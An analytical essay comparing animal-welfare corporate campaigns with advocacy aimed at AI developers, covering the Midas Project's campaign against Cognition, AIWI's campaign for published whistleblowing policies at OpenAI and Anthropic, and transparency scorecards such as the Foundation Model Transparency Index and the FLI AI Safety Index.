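Some food companies may have made their promises under very little pressure. One researcher on social movements recalled, without being able to check it, that The Humane League's British branch won about fifty commitments in its first year with a single employee, mostly by asking companies that nobody had asked before. If that is right, some companies either found the change cheap or thought a campaign likely enough to agree when asked politely. AI critics could look for similar requests that a company would grant if someone raised them with the right person.

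### Cooperative and confrontational groups

Animal campaigners divided the work, with groups such as Compassion in World Farming working closely with industry and groups such as The Humane League willing to use petitions, protests and bad publicity. A company under attack from a confrontational group has more reason to make a deal with a cooperative one, because the deal may protect it. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. It can also occur when an extreme group makes a moderate one seem more reasonable.

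*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* reports an online experiment about internet privacy in which participants played two advertising technology companies and two activist groups. One company already had a basic privacy policy and the other had none. The cooperative group could endorse only one company, and the confrontational group would attack the other. The companies therefore competed for the endorsement by offering privacy protections, which would cost them advertising revenue.

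The more harm the confrontational group threatened, the more the companies offered the cooperative group. Participants playing the cooperative group or its donors also gave some of its resources to the confrontational group to strengthen the threat. Opinions about the other players made little difference, so the effect seemed to come more from the payoffs than from appearances. The company with the existing policy was more likely to win the endorsement even though it offered less. An AI developer with a good reputation for safety might likewise win a critic's cooperation with a smaller concession than a rival would need.

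The experiment is weak evidence about how AI companies would behave. Its rules forced the company under attack to concede, whereas real executives could refuse, sue or wait for the activists to run out of money. The paper also describes the exercise as a way of measuring behaviour within a theory, not as a test of the theory.

A group can cooperate with a company at one time and campaign against it at another. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) worked with McDonald's on animal-welfare policies for nine years, then launched a public campaign called "McCruelty" in 2009 over how the company's suppliers slaughtered chickens. PETA had also bought shares in fast food companies so that it could threaten them with shareholder resolutions. But a group that does both may lose trust. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* cites a business survey that rated the Environmental Defense Fund and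 the World Wildlife Fund high on both influence and credibility. The survey's compilers placed the Rainforest Action Network among "The Uninvited" because of its aggressive campaigns, although companies gave it a middling score for credibility.

AI safety has a similar range of groups, from evaluators such as METR to protest groups such as PauseAI, which calls for halting development of the most advanced systems. Johnston was a board member of PauseAI when he launched The Midas Project. He had noticed in 2023 that the most radical AI groups made extreme demands but protested less confrontationally than many of The Humane League's campaigners. The AI groups' demands may make a request for a test report look moderate, but a company will make concessions to protect itself only if it expects to be targeted.

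Funding also differed. Environmental donors often supported both kinds of group. In 2013, for instance, the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network and more than $100,000 to the Environmental Defense Fund. By late 2024, the Midas Project's largest institutional grant was $31,000, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### Whether the comparison holds

Johnston raised the main objection himself in 2023, before he founded The Midas Project. From years of campaigning, he had concluded that a company usually gives in when it expects a campaign to cost more than the change. He described this as speculation from experience and acknowledged that executives also have other motives, including wanting to do the right thing. For most food companies, switching to cage-free eggs was cheap. They could find the eggs within weeks or months, pay perhaps 10 to 30 percent more for a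 single ingredient, and work out the total cost in advance.

If a safeguard cost $200 million and a campaign had a 30 percent chance of succeeding, the harm from a successful campaign would have to exceed about $667 million for the safeguard to save the developer money. An AI developer that delays a model for safety reasons can't do that calculation, because it doesn't know what falling behind a rival would cost. Johnston's example was Google, which went into a "code red" over competition from AI chatbots even though it had more than 90 percent of the search market. He worried that a campaign would have to create an enormous financial risk before a developer would adopt meaningful safeguards.

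A good reply to the objection is that if a small delay hurts a developer so much in a close race, a critic who can cause one has a powerful threat. Competition therefore increases h as well as c. Johnston found this persuasive and said he had become much less certain of his worry.

Whether a close race between developers helps a critic seems to depend on what the critic asks for. Publishing a policy or a test report is about equally burdensome however close the race is, but the staff, customers and time that a company could lose in a dispute become more valuable as the race tightens. A close race may therefore help critics who want a disclosure. The same may not hold for critics who want a release postponed, because a delay also hurts the company more when the race is close. The critic would also need some way of causing a delay, and a small campaign group would usually have to persuade employees,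 regulators or a court to do it.

The reader who advised The Midas Project to concentrate on employees and policymakers also doubted that animal campaigns had much influence on companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Shoppers can easily avoid a restaurant but may not know whose software their bank uses. Johnston replied that the campaigners had been most successful with foodservice providers, which run canteens for institutions such as hospitals and universities. These providers have few customers, so losing one can mean losing a contract worth millions of dollars. He added that Chicken Watch listed 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors. Many of the manufacturers sell their own brands in shops, but some, such as the chicken producer Perdue Farms, had clearly made commitments as suppliers to other businesses. The reader agreed that they had underestimated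 the campaigns' influence on such companies.

Activists in other fields also began to target supply and distribution chains because some companies were too expensive to attack directly, according to *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016). Baron and Diermeier give the example of the timber company Boise Cascade, which had no public face to damage. The Rainforest Action Network persuaded Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's to stop selling products from old growth forests. Boise Cascade, facing the loss of part of its market, then agreed to stop logging those forests.

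This route still depends on the final customers. Johnston acknowledged that universities and hospitals care about their suppliers' treatment of animals partly because students and patients do. A bank that buys a coding tool has its own reasons to worry that the tool might leak data or write insecure software, and it could require tests for those dangers in the contract. It has less reason to use its bargaining power to reduce the risk that somebody else will build a weapon with the same model. Critics can probably get the most help from business customers on dangers that would affect those customers.

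Switching also has to be practical for customers. Baron and Diermeier cite a study by Monroe Friedman, who found that PETA's campaigns against animal testing succeeded with cosmetics firms and failed with pharmaceutical companies. They attribute the difference to how easily the public could take part. Giving up animal tests would presumably also have cost a drug company much more. A person can change chatbots in a few minutes, but a company that has built its products around one developer's model may need months.

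### The campaign against Cognition

The Midas Project chose its first target with these problems in mind. Johnston thought campaigns against larger companies took more resources to win, which made the leading model developers too large for a new group. He picked Cognition because it seemed to make a high-risk product, was far behind its peers on safety and was too small to ignore a campaign. Cognition was less than a year old, though investors already valued it at $2 billion. Animal groups had also started with small targets, working up from local restaurants that served foie gras to McDonald's.

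Another reader objected that Cognition was the wrong kind of company to target. It appeared to be building on other companies' models without training large ones itself, so many of the worst risks would arise elsewhere. Such companies might also be bought or become irrelevant, and a promise won from them would then be worth little. Johnston broadly agreed that the model developers mattered more, but he wanted to build support and a reputation before taking them on.

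Baron and Diermeier's account of how activists pick targets suggests another weakness in the choice of Cognition. A small company may be easier to hurt, but it isn't necessarily more willing to talk. When the Rainforest Action Network wanted to change the American car industry, it chose Ford over General Motors. Ford had one prominent brand, a chairman with a record of supporting environmental causes and several other groups already campaigning against it. Cognition, by contrast, had just left The Midas Project's emails unanswered, and Johnston's stated reasons for choosing it didn't include a sympathetic executive or allied campaigns.

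The campaign began in June 2024. Cognition published the first version of its *Acceptable Use Policy* on 4 September. The current text forbids customers to use the company's products for malware, phishing, harassment and other abuses, to reverse-engineer them, or to use them to build a competitor. It encourages customers to have people review the code that the products write, but it doesn't commit Cognition to the tests that The Midas Project had demanded. The changelog lists revisions in November 2025 and January 2026, which added information about other companies' usage policies and extended the rules to more of Cognition's products.

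Johnston counted the policy as a response to the campaign, and the timing fits. But software companies commonly publish such rules to protect themselves against customers, and Cognition would probably have needed some anyway as its business grew. If the campaign played a part, it may only have led Cognition to publish the policy sooner. The policy also cost much less than a testing programme, so even a weak threat could have been enough to get it.

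The Midas Project told donors that its reputation and programmes were not yet strong enough to influence AI companies. Johnston suspected that a campaign needs a critical mass of support before companies take the threat to their reputation seriously. At the time, his group's online activism platform had about 60 users. A small group can gain influence by enlisting better-known people. When The Midas Project later organised an open letter to OpenAI about its nonprofit mission, the signatories included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Oliver Hart as well as former OpenAI employees, according to Encode AI's *New open letter raises the pressure on OpenAI to answer key questions*.

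## The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began by asking AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, which set out how staff may report wrongdoing or danger and how the company will protect them. This would take much less work than the testing programme that The Midas Project wanted from Cognition. Six developers had already disclosed that they had such policies, so the documents presumably existed. AIWI also approached companies privately. The public record of the case is fuller than usual, although AIWI wrote much of it.

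AIWI launched the campaign at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington on 30 July 2025. AIWI's press release, *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. More than 30 organisations and experts backed the campaign, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Of the six companies, only OpenAI had already published its policy, after the 2024 row over its non-disclosure agreements.

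### Two levels of transparency

AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, grades six companies on how much outsiders can learn about their whistleblowing systems. At Level 0, which all six had reached, a company discloses that it has a policy, promises in general terms not to retaliate, and gives a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself.

Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice. A company might publish the number of reports it received and resolved, the outcomes, the number of retaliation complaints and the share of whistleblowers who later left. AIWI warns that a low number of reports may mean either that staff have nothing to report or that they don't trust the system. No AI company published such figures when the campaign began, but the practice is common elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published statistics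 on whistleblowing cases.

The Level 1 request was unusually easy to verify because anyone can check whether a policy is on a company's website. However, AIWI's full definition of Level 1 also includes investigation timelines, an appeals process and a clear statement that staff have individually enforceable rights. OpenAI's 2024 policy contained none of these, but AIWI still marked it as meeting Level 1. AIWI seems to have treated publication as enough and left the quality of the policy for later discussion.

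AIWI argues for publication partly on the grounds that whistleblowers often report problems internally before they go to a regulator. Three quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had done so. That figure leaves out everyone who never went to the SEC, including those whose employers fixed the problem, and it doesn't cover AI safety specifically. Internal reporting can be legally risky because, under a Supreme Court ruling, people who report internally but not to the SEC aren't covered by the anti-retaliation protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. They depend more on other laws and on their employer's promises.

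AIWI also interviewed current and former staff of AI companies and found that many did not know about or understand their employer's system. One person felt uncomfortable asking about it. Another said managers would automatically learn who had taken part in whistleblowing training. The campaign page gives no sample size, so these accounts can't show how widespread the problem is. They do suggest that employees would benefit from a policy published on the open web, which they could read without anyone at work knowing.

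A company could object that a published policy reveals little about whether managers follow it, that lawyers have to spend time checking it, and that critics may misread it. AIWI agrees with the first point, which is why it also wants Level 2 data. Checking does take lawyers' time, but probably not much, and companies such as Heineken and the chip equipment maker ASML already publish their policies. A company may also resist because breaches of a published policy are easier to notice, though it would not want to say so.

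### The cease-and-desist letter

AIWI combined its public campaign with private offers of help. At least one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI contacted it and ran a campaign asking its employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. A cease-and-desist letter is a written demand to stop an activity, usually with an implied threat to sue. It has no legal force on its own, but a small non-profit may have to pay a lawyer to answer it.

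AIWI's Karl Koch told Transformer that his group had offered to support the company before and after the launch. He said AIWI had prepared for a reaction like this and was comfortable with its legal position, but regretted the time and energy it had taken. The Information also reported the letter in January 2026, without naming the sender.

Koch still hoped to work with the company. Naming it would have given journalists a story and shown its staff how management had responded to a question about whistleblowing, but it would probably also have ended the private talks. By withholding the name, AIWI kept the option of publishing it later, which might give it some leverage. This also left every company in the campaign under suspicion, including any that had responded politely. Outsiders can't ask the unnamed company for its side of the story or check whether it later published a policy, so they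 can't tell whether AIWI gained anything by withholding the name.

### Anthropic publishes part of its policy

In December 2025, Anthropic became the second of the six to publish a policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the policy partial because it covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary safety framework. Anthropic had not published its policies for handling other misconduct and breaches of the law.

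Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, though it also seems to cover research partners and evaluation organisations. Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, a compliance company. The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer's own conduct go to Anthropic's president instead. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but a report that the company has broken its framework may reflect badly on the officer responsible for the framework even if it doesn't accuse him of anything.

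The limited scope also means the policy covers less if Anthropic weakens the framework. Anthropic revised the RSP in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier promises to pause development. An employee who thinks Anthropic should have paused can't report a breach if the revised text no longer requires a pause. Someone who suspected a breach of the other framework Anthropic uses, to meet its legal obligations, would apparently have to rely on one of the unpublished policies.

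AIWI was more enthusiastic about Anthropic's promise to monitor compliance with the whistleblowing policy and to use internal and external reviews. It said no other leading AI company had made such a promise publicly. But Anthropic did not commit to publishing the results, so it had not reached Level 2. Anthropic had already informally shared some information about use of the system during a review of the RSP with METR, which suggests that it could publish at least some figures. In a July 2026 update to its account of its safety practices, Anthropic listed three channels for safety concerns: an emergency response system, a general forum and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of the RSP, but it did not say how often staff used them.

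Koch's praise of Anthropic for acting without outside pressure may be only partly deserved. Anthropic faced no scandal like OpenAI's, but regulators may have had some influence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists publishing a whistleblowing policy as an example of a healthy risk culture, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted. Anthropic had told the institute in a survey that it expected to share more soon. The survey came after AIWI's launch, so it shows that Anthropic had a plan but not what prompted it.

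### AIWI's private review of OpenAI's policy

OpenAI had already met the Level 1 ask, so AIWI reviewed the quality of its policy and sent the findings to OpenAI's leadership before publishing them. The two sides then discussed the findings. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes the review and identifies the people who contributed to it:

- Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor at EDHEC Business School who leads the group responsible for the international standard on whistleblowing systems;
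- Jennifer Gibson, co-founder of Psst.org, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry;
- Kosmas Zittel and Detlev Böttcher of Whistleblower Netzwerk;
- Ashley Gjøvik, a former Apple employee and whistleblower advocate;
- Sonya Smallets, an employment lawyer in San Francisco.

They knew the subject well but were not neutral. Whistleblower Netzwerk hosts AIWI, and several of the others support whistleblowers or represent employees. The group judged the policy against Transparency International's principles and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It also compared OpenAI's claims with what the company had told the Future of Life Institute about its internal practices.

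AIWI credited OpenAI with publishing the policy, accepting anonymous reports and covering contractors. It also found seven main faults that could deter a well-informed employee from using the system:

- OpenAI's lawyers handled reports even though their duty was to protect the company.
- Nobody independent of management clearly oversaw the system.
- OpenAI published nothing about how well the system worked.
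- Whistleblowers had no assurance of hearing back.
- It was unclear whether employees could enforce the promised protection.
- It was unclear which concerns would lead to an independent investigation.
- OpenAI did not explain who could learn a whistleblower's identity.

On 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had recently revised the policy. The announcement did not mention AIWI. The revision lengthened the policy from three pages to 13, including an appendix for individual countries. Two weeks later, AIWI published a preliminary assessment of the new version against its 13 recommendations, five of which it considered critical. By its count, OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight, including three of the critical five.

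### What changed in the new policy

Readers can check much of this by comparing OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) with OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | No fixed times. People who give their names may get feedback, case by case. | For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. AI safety concerns have no fixed times. |
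| AI safety concerns | Breaches of AI safety laws or company policies count as misconduct. Objections to product launches and other decisions go to the teams responsible. | Staff can raise any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm. These concerns have their own review process. |
| Independence | Staff can report to managers, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous line. Some reports of misconduct go to the board's audit committee. | The compliance team runs the anonymous line and oversees reviews. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning misconduct reports, but does not explain how independent the compliance team is. |
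| Appeals | No process described. | No process described. |
| Enforceability | OpenAI bans retaliation but does not say that staff can enforce the ban in court. | OpenAI defines retaliation more fully, but still does not say that staff can enforce the ban in court. |

The biggest improvement is probably for employees who think a product is dangerous but can't point to a broken rule. Under the 2024 policy, such a concern could easily end up with the team whose decision the employee was questioning. Under the new policy, the compliance team reviews the concern with experts and can take it to senior leaders, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. But OpenAI does not treat this review as a formal investigation. The reviewers mainly check whether the right people made, or are making, the decision with enough information, so they could close a case without deciding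 whether the product is safe.

AIWI counted the new response times as an answer to one of its critical recommendations, without mentioning that they apply only to misconduct. The omission matters for the reports AIWI cares about most. Suppose an engineer discovers that a team skipped a test required by the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. The engineer may have no way of knowing whether the team did so deliberately. If it did, the engineer can report misconduct and should normally get an update within 30 days. If it was an oversight, the report is probably an AI safety concern, which has no deadline.

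AIWI also credited OpenAI with checking on people 30 to 45 days after it closes certain cases, such as those involving retaliation. In the policy, OpenAI says only that it "may" do this.

The compliance team's larger role addresses part of AIWI's complaint about lawyers, but staff can still report misconduct to the legal team. Investigators also discuss their findings with human resources before taking them to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome. OpenAI does not set out a separate route for reports about its most senior executives, but it tells staff they may go to an outside authority at any time without notifying the company.

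That option covers government bodies and legislators, but generally not journalists or groups such as AIWI. The EU appendix describes limited circumstances in which the law may protect people who go public. OpenAI also said in its announcement that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. An employee who briefs an outside critic could therefore still face serious legal risk.

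OpenAI now defines retaliation to include subtle treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. But most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI warns that unless a company makes its policy legally binding, an employee may be unable to sue over a broken promise that goes beyond existing law. AIWI also wanted an assurance that OpenAI would not use attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential, to withhold records of an investigation in a retaliation case, but found none.

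The new policy seems weaker in one respect. In 2024, OpenAI prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The main text of the 2026 policy doesn't repeat this prohibition. It says instead that OpenAI can't use the anonymous line's metadata to identify someone, and that the company will respect requests for anonymity. Those assurances are useful, but they don't clearly forbid a manager from guessing from a report's details who wrote it. AIWI's preliminary assessment doesn't mention the change.

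### How much credit AIWI can claim

AIWI disclosed that OpenAI had told it the company began revising the policy before receiving AIWI's findings. AIWI's comments may still have changed that draft. OpenAI also had legal reasons to revise the policy, including California's SB 53. A draft from before AIWI sent its findings would show which changes came later, but neither side has released one.

The count of eight recommendations doesn't show whether AIWI's advice caused the changes either, only how closely the new policy matches that advice. AIWI both wrote the recommendations and decided which ones OpenAI had addressed, and it had an interest in showing results. Its count also combined significant and partial improvements. By AIWI's own description, OpenAI had only partly resolved two of the three critical issues: the legal team's involvement and the treatment of AI safety concerns. The third,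 communication with whistleblowers, improved only partly too, because there were no deadlines for safety concerns.

To its credit, AIWI published OpenAI's competing explanation alongside its own count and listed many remaining gaps. The Information's coverage was less cautious. It reported that OpenAI had "partially or fully" addressed eight recommendations, according to an excerpt on AIWI's *Press Coverage and Media Appearances* page, but AIWI had not said that OpenAI fully addressed any of them.

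AIWI called its assessment preliminary and promised a fuller one, which it would show to OpenAI for comment before publication. It had also promised an in-depth evaluation of Anthropic's policy. Neither appears to have been published by early October 2026, so the count still reflects AIWI's first reading of OpenAI's policy, which doesn't show how the company handles actual reports.

### The companies that had not published

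By January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies, according to AIWI. A month earlier it had also listed Mistral among the companies that had published nothing or only fragments. The Future of Life Institute (2025) described what the first three had disclosed instead:

- Google's code of conduct, which applies to Google DeepMind, explains where staff can report concerns and bans retaliation.
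- Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the public can't retrieve it.
- xAI said that its employees could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

All three had therefore given some information without letting outsiders read the full rules. None had publicly explained why.

Critics disagreed about how much credit partial disclosure deserved. Praise for partial disclosure gives a company less reason to publish its full policy. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) recommended that Google DeepMind publish a full policy to match OpenAI's. That December, Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, had cited Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. Google had given the institute more details in a survey, but it still had not reached Level 1 of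 AIWI's standard.

Publishing a policy can also attract more criticism than keeping it private. AIWI identified seven main faults in OpenAI's 2024 policy but couldn't examine other companies' unpublished policies in the same detail. It tried to correct for this by arguing that those companies' systems were unlikely to be stronger, since they hadn't published them. This suspicion is reasonable, but secrecy is weak evidence of a bad policy, because a cautious legal department might keep a good one private too.

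The campaign page no longer reliably shows which companies have published their policies. In June 2026, its table still listed Anthropic as below Level 1, although AIWI had counted Anthropic's policy as published six months earlier. It is unclear whether any of the other four has published a full policy since January. The Future of Life Institute's grades for governance and accountability, based on evidence collected until early June, don't show who had published a whistleblowing policy because they also cover company structure. Google DeepMind received a C-, Meta a D+, and xAI and Mistral an F.

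The institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise suppressing dissent. Transformer had described how Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her book criticizing the company. At an event in London, she stayed silent and pointed to her fellow speaker whenever the conversation turned to Facebook.

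## Questionnaires and scorecards that companies answer before publication

Much of what outsiders know about AI companies' unpublished whistleblowing policies comes from a questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute sends to the companies it plans to grade. The institute publishes the answers along with the grades. The Brennan Center's letter about election deepfakes worked similarly, but the institute repeats its questionnaire about twice a year, so a company that answers badly can expect the same questions again.

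A scorecard publicly rates several companies against the same list of safety or transparency criteria. A rater has less need than a campaign group to convince a company that anyone will notice a refusal, because the company knows that the scorecard will appear anyway and include its rivals.

Two AI scorecards illustrate the method. An academic team based mainly at Stanford runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on safety more broadly.

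### From questions to published scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the more elaborate procedure. It awards one point for each of 100 disclosures a company might make about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Companies had four weeks to write a report covering all 100, with up to two more weeks on request. Two researchers scored each item independently, agreed 89.4 percent of the time and discussed the rest. The team then sent every company, including those that hadn't submitted a report, its draft scores with reasons and asked for a first response within a week.

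Many companies responded with long email exchanges and virtual meetings. On average they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 items, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. The final average was only 40.69, so nearly a quarter of all the points came from this stage. (A few of the changes happened because the researchers standardised their scoring.)

Showing companies a draft also helps the rater avoid mistakes, because even specialists can overlook a lot that a company has already published. For companies that submitted nothing, the researchers searched public documents by hand and had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 items per company, and missed information that they had found on eight.

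The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey, combines their answers with public evidence and gives everything to a panel of outside experts. The four-step method in its July 2026 edition does not include showing companies their draft grades.

The institute publishes survey answers in full but not individual panel members' grades. The Stanford team publishes the finished reports and the reason for each score, but describes its conversations with companies only in general terms. Kevin Klyman, one of the team's lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. A colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

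### What a refusal costs

The consequences of refusing depend partly on how prominent a company is. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition, and seven agreed to submit reports. The researchers wrote reports for six more that they considered too significant to leave out. The other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, received no score, so refusing had very few consequences for them.

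One company that declined told the researchers it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another told them its team was too busy. A third argued that this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies focused on business customers. That argument looks weak because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all focus on business customers. The researchers did not reveal which company gave which reason.

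The Future of Life Institute gives companies a little more reason to answer its survey. It counts participation as one of ten indicators of information sharing, and when it rates the quality of whistleblowing policies, it gives zero for anything it has no information about.

### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

| Edition | Criteria | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
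|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 100 original items | 10 | Researchers' search of public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | The same 100 items | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 100 items, nine of them unchanged | 13 | Seven reports by companies, six by the researchers | 41 | 95 |

The 2024 edition provides the best evidence that this kind of engagement produces disclosures. Companies could now use their reports to disclose information they had never published, and on average they did so on 16.6 of the 100 items. Every company that had also been in the 2023 edition disclosed something new. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer each earned about half their points from new disclosures. The companies might have released some of this information eventually, but they released it in documents they wrote for the index, so the link between the engagement and the disclosures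 is unusually direct.

The disclosures varied in importance. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models, and others explained how they enforced their usage policies. But some earned points simply by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data.

In 2025 only half as many companies submitted reports. Stanford CRFM (2025), the Stanford centre that hosts the index, lists the seven as IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers prepared the reports on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Some of the companies' answers would have been very hard to get any other way. IBM, for instance, estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost.

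### Whether transparency fell in 2025

Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has reversed. The averages are poor evidence of how far it has reversed, because the researchers rewrote most of the test. Of the 100 items, 55 were new, and another 36 came from modifying, splitting or merging old ones. In the earlier editions, for example, a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same sentence in both years could therefore have lost a point.

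Other items became easier. The researchers began asking for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them, partly because of what companies had told them. They also gave credit to companies that lacked a piece of information but named the supplier that had it. These changes seem sensible, but they show that companies can use private talks with a rater to influence the criteria as well as their own scores.

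xAI also joined the index and scored 14. Mistral and Anthropic, which had taken part in 2024, no longer wrote their own reports. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but Anthropic's fell by only five, and Meta's fell by 29 even though it submitted a report, so refusal to take part doesn't fully explain the declines.

A company gives better evidence of a decline when it stops disclosing specific facts. AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still one of the top three scorers.

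Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an especially low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, the index can push the least open companies towards the average but will do much less to raise the average.

### The whistleblowing questions

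OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for its summer 2025 edition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them for the winter edition. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section both times. The institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called the participation of five companies a win for transparency.

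xAI's two sets of answers, only months apart, show how hard it is to rely on a survey about an unpublished policy.

| Question | xAI's answer, summer 2025 | xAI's answer, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can an investigation begin without management's approval? | No | Yes |
| Can staff report anonymously? | No | Yes, but the policy specifies no technical protection |
| What does the policy explicitly cover? | Breaches of law, credible safety concerns, pressure to compromise on safety, and misleading statements about AI | Breaches of law |
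| Which listed forms of retaliation does it explicitly forbid? | Five, including dismissal and legal action | None |

Taken literally, xAI's answers mean that its staff gained anonymity and more independent investigations but lost explicit protection for raising most safety concerns. The company may have rewritten its policy, or someone else may have filled in the questionnaire. Outsiders can't tell which because xAI hasn't published the policy.

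In its winter answers, Google DeepMind said its whistleblowing policy was public, linked to Google's code of conduct, and added that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute decided that this did not amount to a public policy. Google DeepMind also chose the strongest available answer on deadlines, which included acknowledging reports within seven days, but the Future of Life Institute gave it zero out of ten for seven-day acknowledgement. The raters may have discounted a promise they couldn't read, or they may have made a mistake.

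### How unpublished policies scored

The institute rates the quality of whistleblowing policies out of ten, using survey answers as well as published documents. A company can therefore score well without publishing its policy.

| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Full policy public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Only by the second edition |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | No |
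| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | No |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |

In winter 2025, Google DeepMind's unpublished policy scored slightly higher than OpenAI's published one. Only one of the rating's 29 items concerns how easily people can find the policy. It is one of eight in its category, and the overall score appears to be the average of five categories. Raising that item's score from zero to ten, as Anthropic did by publishing its policy, therefore adds a quarter of a point to the overall score (10 ÷ 8 ÷ 5). Meta gained 2.5 points between the two editions, after answering the survey for the first time. Some of what Meta described in its answers, including a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks, was still under development.

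The institute also has a separate indicator for whether a policy is public, and its panel decides how much weight to give that indicator when it grades a company's governance. But a company that looked only at the quality scores would have more reason to answer the survey than to publish its policy.

Publishing a policy can lower a company's score. Anthropic said in the winter survey that it fully protected staff who took serious concerns to outsiders when internal channels failed, and the institute gave it ten out of ten for protecting disclosures to the media. Once the raters could read Anthropic's published policy, they gave it zero. The protection may exist in another internal policy, since the published one covers only breaches of the company's safety framework.

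Scores for a single item aren't always comparable over time. OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way reporting fell from ten to zero, although its revised policy still offers an anonymous line. The raters probably changed how they judged the item.

The survey may also have encouraged Anthropic to publish its policy, which it did in December 2025, the same month the institute released its grades. When the institute asked companies with unpublished policies why they kept them private, Anthropic answered that it expected to share more soon. But AIWI had supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies, so the survey and AIWI's campaign were not independent sources of pressure. California's SB 53 gave developers another reason to prepare, because it requires them to provide an anonymous channel for safety reports and send monthly updates to the people who use it.

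### The July 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute sent out its next survey, which had 35 questions, in April 2026. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected until 3 June.

| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
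| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

(OpenAI has a C in the institute's table but a C+ in one sentence of its text. Its score is just below the 2.3 that a C+ represents.)

The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. This may be partly because their answers gave the panel more evidence to give them credit for, but companies that take safety seriously are probably also more willing to answer. Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, so answering doesn't seem to have helped Z.ai much.

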